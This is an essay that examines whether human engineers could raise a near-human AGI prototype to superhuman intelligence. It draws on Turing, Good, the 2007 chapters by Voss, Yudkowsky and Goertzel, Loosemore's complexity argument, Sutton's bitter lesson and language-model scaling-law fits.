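# Whether engineers could improve a near-human AGI prototype into superhuman intelligence

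## The claim and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and solve problems across many domains, at whatever level of ability. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. A near-human prototype is an AGI that is still weaker overall than a competent adult. According to one argument, the engineers who built such a prototype could raise it to human level and beyond by ordinary engineering. They would find where the system fails, work out why, change the design, train it for longer or run it on more hardware, and repeat the process. The machine would not need to be able to redesign itself.

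The argument comes from a debate around 2007, when Peter Voss, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel and others were publishing designs for general AI, but it draws on much older ideas.

### Two older proposals

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing (1950) estimated that writing an adult mind by hand would take sixty programmers fifty years at his own rate of work, even if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He didn't expect anyone to get this child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who "can trace a cause for some weakness" can probably think of a change that will cure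 it.

Turing aimed for machines that could compete with people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good went further and defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

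Readers remember Good for the intelligence explosion but mostly overlook a remark he made a few lines later. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that nobody should bother to build a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could have ultraintelligence "at double the cost". The remark is about budgets, and Good gave no calculation for it, but it is recognisably the engineering claim because it does not require the machine to design anything.

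### The argument in five premises

1. The designers understand how the prototype produces its abilities.
2. They can inspect its thinking and trace its failures to causes.
3. The method that produced the prototype extends to better systems. (The philosopher David Chalmers later called a method of this kind "extendible".)
4. Nothing special happens at human level to stop the improvement.
5. The remaining work is within the reach of human engineers.

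Conclusion: the designers can raise the prototype to human level and then well beyond it, without waiting for the machine to redesign itself.

Premises 1 and 2 make the argument distinctive, but the conclusion does not strictly need either of them. People often improve things they do not understand. Farmers improved wheat and cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was, by breeding from the best of each generation. Turing's experimenter could likewise test one child machine after another without knowing why some learned better than others, though tracing the causes would shorten the search.

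Understanding a system does not guarantee that engineers can improve it as much as they want. They understand heat engines about as well as they understand anything, and they can use thermodynamics to calculate an efficiency that no engine will exceed. A team might know exactly why its prototype fails at long proofs and still have no fix it can afford.

Premises 1 and 2 support premise 5. If the designers can see what is wrong with the prototype, the remaining work looks like a list of repairs that a competent team can complete. Without premises 1 and 2, premise 5 needs other support, such as a long record of improvement by trial, scale and measurement.

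The conclusion depends on the other three premises. If the method cannot be extended, the designers must start afresh, and whatever they build will not be an improvement of this prototype. Premise 4 is needed as well as premise 3 because a method might extend quite some way and then stop at human level, for instance if the machine learned everything it knew by copying people. (A gradual slowdown, in which each gain takes more work than the last, could happen at any level and counts against premise 5 instead.) Premise 5 distinguishes the claim from Good's explosion, because better systems might be possible but beyond what human designers could find, in which case only a cleverer designer would help.

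John Storrs Hall (2007), an engineer and writer, raises a caution in *Self-improving AI* that bears on premises 3 and 4. Even if human intelligence is enough, given time, to build an artificial mind equal to a human one, and that mind could build another of the same level, it does not follow that either the human or the machine can keep improving without limit. Critics called the belief that a learning machine could do so the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall recounts that they had decades of evidence from learning programs that started well but stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. The engineering claim is weaker than the one the critics denied. It requires only that people can build a machine well above the best humans in a finite number of steps, so a proof that no machine can improve itself forever would not refute it.

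Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether designers can improve a near-human prototype past human level. The second is whether, if they do, they will succeed because they understood the system and could look inside it. The answer could well be yes to the first and no to the second, in which case the argument would be right about the outcome but wrong about the reason for it.

### Human level and beyond

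"Human level" is ambiguous without a standard of comparison, which is usually the median adult, the expert or the best human alive. A good chess program of the 1970s could beat the median adult but would usually lose to a grandmaster, so it was at human level only by the first of these standards.

The choice matters because the people who build AI are not median adults. Hall put the IQ that a research scientist needs at about 140, and he wondered whether a fast machine with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one at 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. IQ is a poor scale for machines because psychologists calibrate it on human populations, but his worry still applies, since a system could match the median adult in every area and be useless at AI research.

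Many writers reserve the term AGI for a system that already equals people. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself*, for example, describes AGI as the threshold at which an AI matches or exceeds human intellect across virtually all domains. Under that definition, a near-human AGI is a contradiction in terms. The argument needs the other definition, which separates how general a system is from how capable it is.

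Superhuman intelligence is ability well beyond that of the best humans. It is narrow if it covers a single task, such as a pocket calculator's ability to do long division, and general if it covers nearly all intellectual work. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* similarly describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans "across nearly all cognitive domains". Good's definition was stricter because it allowed no exceptions. The claim about the prototype concerns general ability, so results in one game or on one kind of problem are only indirect evidence about it.

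Speed complicates this. Hall projected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would run a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. It could read a book in a second and write one in two or three hours. His figure implies that speed doubles every year, rather than every two years as Moore's law is usually quoted. He admitted that it is hard not to regard such a machine as more powerful than a human, but he distinguished speed from the limits on what a mind can learn at all. The distinction matters because buying faster chips is about the easiest improvement engineers can make, but it may not overcome those limits, just as a mediocre mathematician who thinks faster may still never find a proof.

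### Programs, networks and training

How well designers understand a system depends largely on how they made it. In a hand-designed program, people write the rules. A programmer might write a rule that marks a message as junk if the sender is unknown and the text mentions a lottery. When the filter makes a mistake, the programmer can read the rules, find the faulty one and rewrite it. Large programs can baffle even the people who wrote them, but someone wrote each line for a reason.

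A neural network is a long calculation and contains no such rules. Its input is the message, converted into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The final number determines whether the message is classed as junk. The weights determine nearly everything about the network's behaviour.

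The weights start out more or less random, and a training program, not a person, adjusts them. For each example, the program compares the network's output with the right answer, computes whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts every weight a tiny amount in the better direction. After enough examples the filter works. The designers wrote the training program and chose the network's size and layout, so they know both exactly. But training produces a file of numbers, billions of them in a large model, and the file doesn't explain why any number has the value it does.

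The language models behind today's chatbots are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each fragment of a word in an enormous body of text from the fragments before it. This is a form of imitation learning, since the right answer is always whatever a person wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, without needing to be shown a solution. A person or a program scores the result, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kind of attempt that scored well more likely.

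Turing tried teaching a machine by reward and punishment, and saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in some language as well. Pretraining also gives a model information beyond rewards and punishments, but does so by correcting the model on every fragment of text. Reinforcement learning then starts from a system that has already learned a great deal.

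Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with 30 billion weights and a trillion fragments of text needs about 2 × 10²³ operations. Developers can increase training compute by buying more chips or running them for longer. Inference compute, the arithmetic a finished model performs when people use it, is counted separately.

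A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Developers run several models on it and compare the scores. Benchmarks matter to the argument because engineers can use them to find out that a change has helped without knowing why, which is how the farmers worked.

None of this would have surprised Good or Turing much. Good believed that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought. He also expected an artificial neural network to take care of most of the problem of meaning, provided that its designers found the right parameters by trial and error. Turing described the trouble with premise 1 in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". His hopeful remark about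 tracing causes is in the same paper.

### Who does the design work

Ordinary engineering is improvement that human designers direct, using any tools they like. In recursive self-improvement, the AI itself does the decisive design work on its successors. This work consists of choosing what to improve, devising the change and judging whether it succeeded, but not typing, even when typing takes most of the time.

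Engineers use compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into instructions a processor can execute, to build better compilers. A compiler often translates the source code of its own next version, but it doesn't design that version. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, calls this pattern weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input to better versions of itself, as railways were when they carried the material for more track. Strong recursion would require a technology that can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which has never happened as far as the essay's author knows.

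An engineer with an AI coding assistant is harder to place. If she specifies a function and the assistant writes it, the assistant is acting as a very good compiler. But she may ask only for a cheaper training run, and the assistant may come up with a method that nobody on her team had thought of. She then sets the goal and judges the result, but the AI devises the method. This case falls between the two terms, so an accurate description has to state who did which part. The amount of code the AI wrote doesn't settle this. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, but that figure doesn't show who decided what the code was for. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint that replaces the two categories with a scale of five levels. People lead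 development at the bottom, and towards the top the AI finds its own weaknesses and eventually improves the way it improves.

An AI that sets its own research agenda counts as recursively self-improving if the research is on its own successors. It chooses which weakness to work on, designs the experiments and decides what goes into the next system. People may still make the chips and pay for the electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines autonomous recursive self-improvement as requiring limited human direction, but not independence from human infrastructure. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its own hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. That seems too strict for a question about who does the design, since human engineers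 also buy their chips from others.

Many writers use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved systems then help further, which could include the engineer with her coding assistant. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines it by its effect, requiring that each system help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, and that these gains continue in later systems. A laboratory could meet either definition while people made every important decision, so a headline announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun may be true and still describe ordinary engineering.

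## The 2007 proposal: build a mind its designers can understand, test and correct

In 2007 Springer published *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection of papers edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Two of its chapters, by Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky, contain most of the positive case that engineers could improve a near-human prototype into a superhuman intelligence. Both men had put their texts online in 2002, when the editors still planned to call the book *Real AI*. Because they wrote that early, they had small computers in mind.

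Voss came to AI from business rather than academia. According to Faggella's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, Voss listed a software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, sold it, and spent ten years studying intelligence before he founded Adaptive A.I. to build an intelligent machine.

### Voss's small prototype

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. A system can meet that definition while knowing very little, so he proposed starting with a series of small prototypes that learned in the right way and leaving performance for later. The early versions would not need sharp vision, robot bodies, formal logic or language. He cited Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking as evidence that a mind can reach a high level with severely limited senses or movement.

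Voss wanted engineers to design the learning mechanism rather than evolve it. Programmers can "evolve" software by generating random variants and keeping the ones that score best, but Voss objected that the results are opaque because variants are selected only for their scores. Engineers can divide a designed system into modules, document each one's purpose and build in debugging aids, so that several teams can work on it at once. He thought copying the brain was a mistake for similar reasons, and because people had built aeroplanes without first reverse-engineering birds.

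His list of features a designed mind could have includes several that bear directly on premises 1 and 2, that the designers understand the prototype and can inspect its thinking. The system would be able to retrace its own decisions accurately. Its stored patterns could carry labels, and its internal parameters would be open to view. The designers, and eventually the machine, would have access to the design specifications.

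Voss didn't promise complete understanding, however. In the same chapter he recommended a willingness to "implement poorly understood algorithms" as part of an engineering approach. He also wanted the system to acquire all its own knowledge and keep it in one large network that reorganised itself as the system learned. The designers would therefore know what each mechanism was for, but they would have to inspect the network to find out what the system had learned.

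The drawback of letting a system form its own concepts is that some of them will be harder for its designers to understand. Voss and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, showed this when they compared the prototype with Goertzel's Novamente, a system that combined something like a neural network with explicit representations of logic, cause and time. They granted that Novamente's internal states were relatively easy to understand, but objected that its designers had written some of the meanings in by hand, so these might have no connection with anything the system had experienced.

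The prototype ran on a single PC with a 2-gigahertz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. Software sensors and controls connected it to a two-dimensional virtual world. It stored what it sensed as lists of feature values and compared each new input with the stored patterns, allowing for some difference. Feedback strengthened or weakened the links between patterns and actions. Voss reported that the prototype could process several complex patterns a second against a store of well over a million features. He was aiming for roughly animal-level ability.

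Voss planned three tests. In the first, the system would watch a simulated factory and raise the alarm when something abnormal happened. In the second, it would move an artificial eye on spoken command and name at least a hundred objects. In the third, the "Maze Explorer", it would learn to find its way around a virtual world. Voss admitted that programs had done all these things many times before, but said it would be new for one system to do them all without being programmed for each task.

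He gave no results for the tests, and he acknowledged that nobody had an agreed measure of low-level general intelligence. The lack of a measure is a difficulty for the proposal, because he had used a similar point against artificial evolution. He argued that no known function measures general intelligence on a single scale, so evolution would have no clear target to optimise. Engineers who test and correct a prototype also need to know whether each change helped. They could judge this partly from a large set of separate tests, but an evolutionary program could use such tests too.

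### One failure, traced and corrected

In the Maze Explorer test, the prototype steers an object through a world of other objects, some harmful and some rewarding, and has to work out which is which. Suppose a fast red ball damages it early on. The prototype stores the pattern "red, round, moving at speed 8" and links it to turning away. The pattern has a tolerance of 1 on speed, so it matches anything red and round that moves at between 7 and 9. Later the designer puts a motionless red ball at the end of a corridor as a reward. The prototype turns back every time the ball comes into view.

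At first the designer sees only a poor score. She replays the run, stops it when the explorer turns, and sees that the motionless ball matched the pattern for the dangerous one. The tolerance on speed is now 8, so the pattern covers every red ball from speed 0 to speed 16. She searches the log and finds that the learning rule raised the tolerance by 1 after each of seven further collisions, even though all seven balls were moving at between 7 and 9. Nothing ever lowered it, because an explorer that avoids all red balls never finds out that some are harmless.

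If she cut the link between the pattern and the turn, the explorer would collect this reward, but it would also start running into fast red balls again, and the faulty rule would make the same mistake with green ones. She instead changes the rule so that a collision widens the tolerance only if the ball's speed fell outside the existing range, and only far enough to include that speed. She clears the explorer's memory and repeats the training. The tolerance stays at 1 and the explorer reaches the reward. She then tests it in other mazes, including some where motionless red balls do harm, to check whether the repair has made it slow to learn about real dangers.

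This is roughly what Turing hoped for when he wrote about tracing the cause of a weakness. The designer searched the log once instead of making what might have been hundreds of trial-and-error changes to the learning rule, and the repair improved the explorer's behaviour with objects the designer hadn't looked at.

### From mazes to abstract reasoning

The maze is an easy case. If a much later version of the prototype produces a bad plan for a chemistry experiment, can the designer do the same thing?

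She can if abstract thought comes from the same mechanisms that steered the explorer, as Voss believed. He wrote that high-level cognition needs "only modest structural improvements from animal capability", and pointed to the small genetic differences between people and higher animals, the short time in which human thought evolved, and evidence from child development. He called the idea controversial. His own list of ten remaining improvements included deduction, abstract concepts, language and the learning of logic, which most people would consider the greater part of human intelligence.

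The evidence from evolution is suggestive, but it doesn't show how hard the improvement would be for engineers. A few genetic changes may have been enough for evolution to get from an ape to a human, but engineers would have to start from something as good as an ape and find the equivalent changes themselves. If abstract thought needs a mechanism that the prototype lacks, debugging the prototype in the maze won't supply it.

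The designer also has to be able to understand the record. Speed tolerance is a single number with an obvious meaning, but a concept such as "catalyst" may draw on thousands of others that the system formed earlier, and she may find no single entry for it. Even if every entry is perfectly labeled, the fault may not be in any single one. For example, each of fifty steps in a plan can be defensible while the plan as a whole relies too heavily on a doubtful measurement.

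Finally, she must be able to recognise the system's mistakes. This is easy when the explorer misses a reward. But once the system reasons better than its designers, they may be unable to tell an error from an idea they haven't thought of. They would then need a check that doesn't depend on their own judgement, such as running the experiment or having a program verify a proof. Such checks exist for mathematics and parts of engineering, but for a legal strategy or a theory of history they are slow or missing.

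Voss expected repairs to make up less and less of the work, because once the fundamental functions worked, the system would gain most of its further ability through teaching and learning. He conceded that scaling it up from one PC to human-level storage and processing would take "very substantial resources".

Voss also divided the system's improvement into two phases. People would first code a few carefully chosen basic skills with which the system could gather knowledge. Eventually it would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. Voss called such a system seed AI. He didn't say how intelligent it would have to be before it could take over its own improvement. Up to that unspecified point, his chapter supports the claim that engineers could improve the system. Beyond it, he relied on recursive self-improvement.

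### What programmers do and what the AI does

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, was more specific about the division of labour. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, and like Voss he wanted to begin with something primitive but complete. He thought a mind consists of many specialised parts that depend on each other, rather than being built on a single principle of intelligence. The programmers' first job was therefore to get crude versions of all the parts working together. They could then develop this "complete but imbecilic mind".

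He thought designers had a large advantage over evolution because they can change many things at once. DNA has 64 three-letter codes but uses them to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. If evolution assigned one of the spare codes to a new amino acid, it would wreck the organism unless millions of matching changes happened elsewhere in its DNA at the same time. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes like this, such as altering a file format and updating every program that reads it.

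Yudkowsky went on to list advantages that a designed mind might have over a human one. Some of them would be useful to human engineers straight away:

- **More hardware.** The human line took about five million years to reach a sixfold increase in prefrontal brain capacity over what is normal for primates. With computing power doubling every 18 months, chips would cover the same factor in 3.9 years, and a successful project could buy more of them sooner.
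- **Speed.** Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor executes billions of steps one after another.
- **Access to its own workings.** People can think about their thoughts but not about how they store a memory or direct their attention. Computers can also keep exact traces of what they did and save perfect copies of their state, which the designer in the maze example relies on.
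- **Pooling.** Machines could exchange memories and skills directly, or a project could put all its hardware into one mind. Yudkowsky remarked that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

These are possibilities, and he acknowledged that the strengths of ordinary programs may not carry over to a real AI. The comparison of brains and chips measures hardware, not intelligence. He also thought that evolution had put more design effort into the lower levels of the human mind than a programming team of reasonable size could match.

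Yudkowsky described a gradual handover of the work of improving the AI from the programmers to the AI itself. At first, the AI does no more for its programmers than an optimising compiler, which makes code run faster without altering what it does. Later it can improve a few of its own small components, using simple measures of success that the programmers supply. This is mainly useful as a sign of progress. As the AI gets better, it takes over a significant share of the work, though nearly all the progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. Eventually the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, and the only difference is that the programmers are better at it or have more time. He saw the obvious next steps as the AI matching the programmers and then surpassing them.

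Most of this is ordinary engineering, and it could produce what he called infrahuman AI, whose intelligence has the same basic character as ours but is substantially inferior. This is close to the near-human prototype in the argument. But he thought humans were bad programmers because they have no natural sense for code, and compared them to a painter with no visual cortex who puts down one pixel at a time. He suggested giving the AI such a sense, and expected that it might then program better than people before it matched their general intelligence. If he was right, premise 5 is doubtful, because the people who would have to improve the prototype past human level are bad at programming.

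He also said that programmers should not play a permanent part in forming the system's individual concepts, because he expected that to damage the system. In the maze, they would repair the learning rule and leave the explorer to work out for itself which balls are dangerous.

Yudkowsky's best contribution to the argument concerns premise 4, that nothing special happens at human level. He pointed out that humans are the first species to become clever enough to study how minds evolve. We notice our own level of intelligence because we have it, not because evolution reached a limit there. If there are basic limits on intelligence, "it would be an astonishing coincidence if they centered on the human level". An AI would reach human level and stay there only if every route to improvement, including faster chips, closed at that point. He accepted that such a bound was conceivable but knew of no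 evidence for one.

This argument against a natural barrier is persuasive. It is much weaker against a barrier that comes from the method, such as learning only by copying people, because it is no coincidence if a copy stops at the level of the original. It also does not establish who would improve the machine further, which premise 5 covers.

### Copying a brain first and understanding it afterwards

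Voss and Yudkowsky both assumed that designers would need some theory of intelligence before they could build a mind. Goertzel considered the reverse order, in which the mind comes before the theory, in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), a response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected human-level AI to arrive through emulation, or copying a human brain in software closely enough for the copy to think. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that scanning a brain would not explain how it works.

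Goertzel answered that researchers could observe and alter an emulated brain in ways they can't with a living one. To learn what a circuit does, a neurologist may have to wait for a patient whose stroke has destroyed it, and can't restore the circuit for comparison. With an emulation, a researcher could save the brain's state, switch the circuit off and ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask the same question with the circuit on. This would isolate the circuit's effect, and she could repeat the experiment for thousands of circuits. Goertzel expected such work to yield, within years or decades, a science of intelligence that engineers could use to design better minds.

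On this view premise 2 comes first and eventually produces premise 1. That makes the engineering claim easier to defend, because the prototype's builders don't have to understand it at first. It also makes the claim depend heavily on the step from experiments to theory. Being able to switch off any circuit would remove the practical obstacles that hold up brain research today, but the results might still not yield principles simple enough for an engineer to use. "Years or decades" is a wide range, and if the science takes forty years, people may well by then have improved the emulation by cruder means, starting with faster hardware.

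Goertzel thought there were likely routes besides emulation. He discussed an AI that is not humanlike and learns by acting in virtual worlds, which is closer to what Voss was building. He also didn't see human ability as a natural place to stop. In a talk published early in 2007, he complained that "human level" set the goal too low and was poorly defined for a mind very different from ours (Goertzel, 2007).

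### What became of the projects

Neither Voss nor Goertzel has claimed to have reached human level, and their work has not produced the near-human prototype that designers were supposed to inspect and correct. We therefore can't learn from their companies' later history whether the routine would succeed on such a prototype. The companies struggled to keep anyone working on general intelligence long enough to find out.

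Adaptive A.I. finished its first engine in 2008, and that year Voss launched Smart Action to sell the technology, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*. The product answered telephone calls for companies. In Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, Voss said that commercial work had helped validate his approach but had shifted the company's focus to solutions for particular customers. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said. He told Faggella that this happened because writing human knowledge into a system by hand always gets good results more quickly and cheaply than making it learn. His 2002 chapter had warned that commercial considerations can divert a project in this way.

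In 2014 he founded a separate company, AGI Innovations, for a 30-month project to build the next engine. His current company, Aigo, has the same double purpose. Intel's podcast introduced him as the head of a firm working towards AGI while selling a chatbot platform to companies such as 1-800-Flowers. The Atlas Society's promotional biography, *Peter Voss*, calls the engine "proto-AGI" and credits it with replacing thousands of call-centre agents. If that figure is right, the engine is commercially useful, but answering customers' calls is poor evidence of general ability.

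In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) wrote that the field had made little demonstrable progress towards AGI in some twenty years. They dismissed the statistical approach behind ChatGPT as lacking a clear path to AGI, and offered an architecture, a development plan and some preliminary results. Voss had offered much the same in 2002, when he also complained that researchers paid too much attention to back-propagation, the standard way of calculating adjustments to a neural network's weights. Today's language models learn by back-propagation, and they have the same opacity that he disliked in evolved programs.

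Yudkowsky ended his chapter by saying that he would try to build a mind as soon as the Singularity Institute found the money. The institute never built one, and turned instead to studying how to make such a mind safe.

Goertzel's project lasted longer, under several names. It began as Webmind, became Novamente, and in 2008 provided part of the code for OpenCog, an open-source framework for building general AI. OpenCog Hyperon is a later redesign of that framework. In his 2007 talk, Goertzel predicted that one exciting announcement would set off a renaissance of AGI research within 5 to 15 years. Interest did surge within that period, but because of the success of large neural networks.

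Goertzel is still working on the problem. In July, the AI Collective (2026) named him as chief executive of SingularityNET and a speaker at the AGI conference. In January, he had written in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026) that "we're not there yet" on machines that match human thinking. He also predicted that business systems would that year check a language model's answers with symbolic reasoning tools, the sort of explicit machinery that Voss and Legg had criticised in Novamente.

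## Whether engineers must understand intelligence in order to improve it

Goertzel hoped that researchers could copy a brain and then study the copy to learn how the brain produces its abilities (premise 1). He was replying to McDermott's objection, in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), that even a perfect copy would not reveal what the brain's neurons compute. The prospect of copying a brain soon is therefore weak evidence that we will understand intelligence soon afterwards.

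Engineers already face a version of this problem. They can copy a trained network's weights exactly in minutes without learning anything about how the network works.

In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel replied that Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 but put the singularity, when machine intelligence would far exceed our own, in 2045. Goertzel didn't claim that copying a brain would be enough to explain how it works, but Kurzweil's forecast allows sixteen years for researchers to experiment on emulated brains. Kurzweil therefore didn't overlook the problem, but his forecast doesn't show that sixteen years would be enough, because he based the gap on projections of computing power and not on an estimate of how hard the research would be.

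### When the parts do not explain the whole

McDermott's objection is compatible with patient research eventually succeeding. Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, argued in 2007 that such research might never succeed, because intelligence probably arises from a complex system. He meant a system whose many parts interact so intricately that nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules governing the parts.

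The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a simple example of such a system. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. None of the rules involves movement, yet one pattern of five cells, the glider, moves diagonally across an empty grid forever. People discovered the glider by running the rules and watching. Conway had chosen those rules in much the same way, after trying many others.

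Loosemore conceded that nobody could prove that minds are like this, because a proof would require the derivation he thought impossible. His evidence was that every proposed design for an intelligent system, once it includes a way of learning, contains the sort of interactions that make other systems complex. If he was right, designers can't start with the behaviour they want and work back to the mechanisms that would produce it. He wanted them to build large numbers of systems, vary the mechanisms systematically and measure the effect of each variation.

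He also warned that some of the mechanisms a human-level mind needs might make no sense in terms of thoughts or goals, so no designer would think of adding them. A team whose prototype lacked them could make sensible repairs for decades and never reach human level. This possibility casts doubt on premise 3, that the method extends, as much as on premise 1.

One reply is that programmers can't prove a large program correct either, but still write useful ones by testing them. This shows that engineers can tolerate some complexity. But testing is also most of what Loosemore was recommending.

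He also predicted that if researchers ignored him, they would make small advances that never added up to general intelligence, and would always conclude that they hadn't done enough work yet. This is harder to assess, because a field working on a very hard problem would look the same. Only rapid progress could provide much evidence about whether he was right, and when it came, it supported him on some points and not on others.

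### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in seventy years of AI research that Sutton thought his colleagues were reluctant to accept. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying, but progress levels off. Eventually a more general method overtakes theirs by using far more computation.

Speech recognition was one of his examples. In a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants relied on what people knew about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods that needed more computation and less knowledge, and these won. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In computer vision,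 researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, then replaced them with neural networks that learned what to look for.

Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan their projects as if the amount available were fixed. He also thought the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and wanted designers to build in only the methods a system needs to discover things for itself. He and Loosemore agree that nobody will find a simple description of what a mind contains, but Sutton sees this as no great obstacle because a system can learn the contents without anyone describing them. Voss had also wanted his system to acquire its own knowledge, though he expected engineers to be able to inspect the result.

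The essay draws on selected historical cases, and Sutton wrote only that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily". His examples also still include human insight. He noted that vision networks use convolution, a technique people devised that applies the same small detector to every part of an image. On Sutton's account, designers still have to design how a system learns, even if they have no theory of what it will know.

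### Predicting the loss

Language models became the main test of this approach. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, which is a word or fragment of a word, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave it a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 1%, the loss is 4.61. Researchers report the average over a large sample of text.

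Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size, data or training compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the width and depth of the network made little difference within a wide range. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their results:

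L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of weights in the model, also called parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.
- A and α set how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how fast that addition shrinks as the model grows.
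- B and β do the same for the limited amount of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann and his colleagues had tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The first row below gives the refitted formula's result for Chinchilla, and the other rows change the size of the model and the amount of text.

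| Weights | Tokens | Compute | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1× | 0.0503 | 0.1249 | 1.992 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 4× | 0.0640 | 0.0583 | 1.940 |

The model in the second row takes as much compute to train as Chinchilla but predicts text less well, because it is too large for the amount of text it is trained on. DeepMind had built its earlier model Gopher in roughly those proportions. The loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the third row, quadrupling the compute raises the typical probability the model gives to the right token from about 13.9% to 14.4%.

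Kaplan's team had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team recommended multiplying both by about 3.2, which keeps the training text near 20 tokens per weight.

Researchers have since explained much of the disagreement. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, roughly reproduced Kaplan's result from Hoffmann's formula by restricting it to small models and not counting the weights that convert tokens into numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, instead attributes the disagreement to Kaplan's use of measurements from early in training. Neither explanation involves a theory of intelligence. The researchers improved the advice by training more models and checking how they had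 counted weights.

Hoffmann's fit also had faults. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the original constants didn't match them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too coarsely. Even without the rounding, the original constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.921, which differs from the corrected figure by more than the gain from quadrupling the compute. They also imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann's team had used 20. The corrected constants give about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that this ratio holds despite discrepancies of up to 15.2% in how researchers count the weights.

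Forecasts far beyond the largest training run are much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute, the equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Better fitting would narrow some of these ranges, but on artificial data they found a 75-fold difference between fits that were both within 1% of the best possible. A laboratory can use such a curve to plan its next model, but it would be rash to use it to budget for a model several generations away.

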